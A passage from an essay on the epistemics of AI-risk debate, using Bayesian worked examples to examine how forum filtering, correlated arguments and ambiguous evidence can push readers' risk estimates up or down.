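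*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, applies similar reasoning to the backfire effect, in which people shown arguments against their view come to hold it more firmly. If a person assumes that an opponent has chosen the best evidence available, weak evidence suggests that the opponent had nothing better. A weak argument against AI risk could therefore reasonably raise a reader's estimate of that risk, if its author had really looked for a good one.

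### When nobody knows the strength of the filter

Nobody can tell a LessWrong reader what share of the anti-risk arguments gets through. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the forum passes on all of them and that it passes on half. After seeing eight arguments for risk and two against, the reader should be 84% sure that there is a filter. The split is evidence of a filter because, without one, it would be unlikely unless the risk were high, and the reader began by thinking a high risk unlikely. The reader's estimate should therefore be 30%, which is closer to the 25% estimate with a filter than to the 56% estimate without one.

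The danger of this reasoning is that a reader convinced from the start that the risk is low can attribute any number of pro-risk arguments to a filter. A convinced pessimist can likewise explain the lack of anti-risk arguments by saying they are bad. Both have done the arithmetic correctly but disagree about how forums work, and evidence about moderation and voting could settle that disagreement without settling how dangerous AI is.

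Reading more on the same forum doesn't help much. Suppose a reader sees thousands of arguments, and 80% are pro-risk. They would see the same share if the risk were high and the forum passed on three eighths of the anti-risk arguments, or if the risk were low and the forum passed on one sixth. The reader can become certain of the 80% figure without knowing which case they are in.

A reader has to learn about the filter from other evidence. They could look for anti-risk arguments in places with different writers and voters, and check how many also appear on the forum. They could also compare how the moderators treat similar posts from each side.

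Some people already make a rough allowance for one-sided arguments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who works for a careers organisation described finding the arguments of highly worried people persuasive, arriving at a fairly high estimate, and then lowering it to about 5% because of worries about selection. The same person pointed out that worried people who expect this discount have a reason to state more extreme figures. If they do, readers also have to guess how much exaggeration to remove.

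Filtering can also hide arguments for risk. If responsible people keep the most alarming ones private, a reader of the forum should raise their estimate of the risk by more than the visible arguments suggest.

Treating arguments like coin flips may have a deeper problem. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski claims that a mathematical observation causes trouble for the whole Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence. He connects it to the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims one has not yet proved. Many arguments about AI are like steps in a proof, because they draw out consequences of what the reader already knew. It is much less clear how to update on these than on a reported coin flip, so the figures above show the direction of the correction better than its size.

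### Many arguments, few reasons

The calculation also assumed that the arguments were independent. If the eight pro-risk arguments are three arguments restated in different ways, the reader has three pro-risk arguments against two anti-risk ones. Even without a filter, the likelihood ratio then falls to 1.5 and the estimate to 14%. With the filter that passes on half of the anti-risk arguments, the estimate falls to about 8%, below the reader's starting estimate.

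Different arguments can also share a premise. Many pro-risk arguments, for example, assume that AI systems will become far more capable than people. If a catastrophe requires that premise, and a reader gives the premise a 50% chance of being true, no number of arguments that take it for granted can justify an estimate above 50%. Going higher would require arguments for the premise itself.

Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If n measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth only

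n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight measurements are worth about 2.6, and 80 are worth about 3.2. Arguments are not measurements, but the lesson probably carries over. After the first few arguments of a given kind, more of them add very little.

The forum user 1a3orn has claimed that having many arguments is not a merit in itself. Gyges endorses this claim in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, the annotated list of sceptical writing mentioned earlier, and tries to act on it. He included only pieces that overlap little and that would each considerably strengthen the case for doom if they were wrong. He admits, though, that some of his own essays on the list are a little redundant.

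The length of a list of arguments doesn't show how many separate reasons it contains, because a long list might contain one reason or twenty. But eight independent arguments are worth far more than one, and people who are confident of a true conclusion often do have many separate reasons for it.

Gyges's rule suggests a test forum members could apply to their own views. In the unfiltered example, a reader who discovered that one of the eight pro-risk arguments was worthless should lower their estimate from 56% to 46%. If members discover that an argument is worthless and their estimates don't change, the argument may never have contributed to those estimates, or it may have depended on a premise that other arguments still support.

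Gyges thinks this has happened. Some early writers worried that an AI in somebody's basement could rapidly improve itself until it overpowered everyone. Today's systems need far too much computing power for that, so Gyges argues that anyone who counted the basement scenario among their reasons should be less worried now. He sees no such change, and infers that belief in inevitable doom does not depend on evidence.

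The inference is too quick, because members may have lowered their estimates for that reason and raised them for another, such as the speed of AI progress or the break-ins of July 2026. *Varieties of Doom* offers a different explanation. People use the word "doom" for several interlocking outcomes, so refuting one rarely changes anyone's mind. Holding on to the belief may be reasonable if the outcomes support one another, but then a member should not count each one as a separate reason to worry.

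Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Their arguments that an AI would struggle to get laboratory equipment, build robots or keep its power supply may all depend on the premise that it would have little control over the physical world. A forum commenter made a related point about takeover plans. If most of the plans would fail for the same few reasons, an AI gains little by having many of them, and a worried reader shouldn't treat each one as another independent chance of disaster.

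### Careful reasoners also polarize

People sometimes infer bad reasoning when a group becomes more extreme after discussion. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, using simulated people who reason as well as possible. Their framework is called NormAN, short for Normative Argument Exchange across Networks.

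Each simulation starts with a claim that is either true or false, such as that a patient has lung cancer. The program then generates facts with realistic probabilities, so an abnormal X-ray is more likely if the patient has cancer. Each agent discovers some of the facts and passes them on, one at a time, to its neighbours in a network. The agents all know the correct probabilities, update their estimates by Bayes' rule and never count a fact twice, so two agents disagree only when they know different facts.

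One set of simulations used a balanced world with three possible facts in favour of the claim and three equally strong ones against it. Even so, groups whose members leaned one way after their own research leaned further that way after they shared their findings.

Suppose two members each start with a 10% estimate of the risk, and each has found four pro-risk arguments and one anti-risk argument, all different, on a forum with no filter. Each should then estimate the risk at 27%. When they share their arguments, they have eight to two, and both should move to 56%. Neither has conformed or exaggerated. Each member's four-to-one split is evidence about what an unbiased search finds, and a second independent split strengthens that evidence.

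Assaad and colleagues argue that we should expect an imbalance of arguments on questions of fact. If a claim is true, strong evidence for it is more common than equally strong evidence against it. Earlier simulations, such as Mäs and Flache's, stipulated the number of arguments on each side. In NormAN, the imbalance comes from the truth of the claim, as in Bensinger's explanation.

However, unlike forum members, the agents know exactly how strong each piece of evidence is, and nobody blocks any of it. NormAN also has a setting in which agents share only the strongest fact for the side they favour. Agents who receive it add it to what they know without considering why the speaker chose it, which is the mistake in the coin example. That does no harm if the group keeps talking until everyone knows every fact. If the discussion stops earlier, the agents can end up with a lopsided selection of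 facts and treat it as complete.

### When members can see the shift coming

A reader who can predict that a forum will raise their estimate may seem to be reasoning badly. Suppose the reader who starts at 10% plans to read ten arguments from the forum that passes on half of the anti-risk ones, and to ignore the filter. On average, they will finish at about 25%, and at 22% even if the risk is low. They could work this out before reading any posts. A reader who allowed for the filter would sometimes go up and sometimes down, but would average exactly 10%.

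In standard Bayesian reasoning, a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. If someone knows that good evidence will on average make them more worried, they should already be more worried.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, points out that people break this rule all the time. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study, and had no opinion on a particular technical dispute. Most Oxford students took one side and most Harvard students the other, so he could predict his eventual view from his choice of university, even though that choice was no evidence about the dispute. Dorst also observes that anyone who decides to read only the direst climate reports can expect to become more pessimistic. An Effective Altruism Forum writer noticed that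 people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates of AI risk, and suspected that social pressure was the cause.

Dorst argues that such changes, which most people would call irrational, can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how to respond to it. In his example, a person must decide whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. Someone who finds a word knows that it can, but someone who doesn't may have missed one, so they should only slightly lower their confidence that one exists.

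Suppose half of all such puzzles have a solution, and a player finds half of the solutions that exist. A quarter of the time, the player's confidence that a solution exists rises from 50% to 100%. If the player knew exactly how often they miss a solution, their confidence should fall to 33% the rest of the time, and the average would still be 50%. But if they are unsure of their own ability and their confidence falls only to 45%, the average is 59%. After a hundred puzzles, they will be confident that more than half have solutions, when only half do. Yet each separate judgement is, on average, more accurate than staying at 50%.

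Dorst suggests that arguments can work the same way, because a person's existing beliefs may make it easier to recognise flaws in the other side's arguments than in their own. LessWrong readers can easily find replies to the common arguments against high risk, which make the flaws in those arguments clear. They may have to look for flaws in pro-risk arguments themselves, and if they find none, they can't tell whether the argument is sound. Their risk estimates could therefore rise over the years even if they examine every argument honestly.

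It is debatable whether this is rational, because a player of word puzzles should keep a record of missed solutions and learn to drop to 33%. Readers don't find out the answers to arguments about AI catastrophe, so nobody can keep such a record for them, and the ambiguity may be permanent. But a reader who knows that flaws are easier to see on one side can still make some allowance for that, and seems to be at fault if they make none.

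Dorst has another reason to doubt that predictable changes of opinion are always irrational. He thinks a person can't coherently believe something and also believe that it is irrational for them to believe it. If such changes are always irrational, a forum member who could have predicted their own must either give up the new opinion or insist that they are an exception. The same is true of sceptics who joined a university department or company full of other sceptics.

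### What makes a raised estimate an error

A member's estimate can be wrong without any fault in their reasoning. A newcomer who has no idea that a filter exists may respond perfectly to what they have seen and still finish far too high. Critics of the forums often move from "the estimate is too high" to "the members reason badly", but each needs separate support. For the estimate to be too high *because of* a one-sided set of arguments, all of the following must be true:

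1. The forum passes on a smaller share of the sound anti-risk arguments than of the sound pro-risk ones. If it only removes bad arguments, and treats both sides alike, it has done its readers a service.
2. The member has not met the missing arguments elsewhere or thought of them alone. A machine-learning researcher who reads LessWrong in the evenings may hear plenty of objections at work.
3. The missing arguments would change the member's mind. If they repeat points that the member already knows, or depend on a premise that the member has good reason to reject, their absence makes no difference.
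4. The member has made too little allowance for what is missing. Someone who already marks down their estimate may have corrected for the filter, or even overcorrected.
5. Nothing else pushes the estimate too low by a similar amount.

A critic who claims that the member also reasoned badly must show that the member had good reason to suspect the filter. This is easier to do for someone who has read the Sequences than for someone who joined the forum last week.

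The fifth condition is easy to overlook. In the worked example, the reader who ignored the filter went from 10% to 56%, when they should have stopped at 25%. But the ten arguments don't justify starting at 10%. If the reader had had good reason to start at 30%, and had then allowed properly for the filter, they would also have arrived at 56%. In that case, the careless reader's two mistakes, starting too low and ignoring the filter, would have cancelled out.
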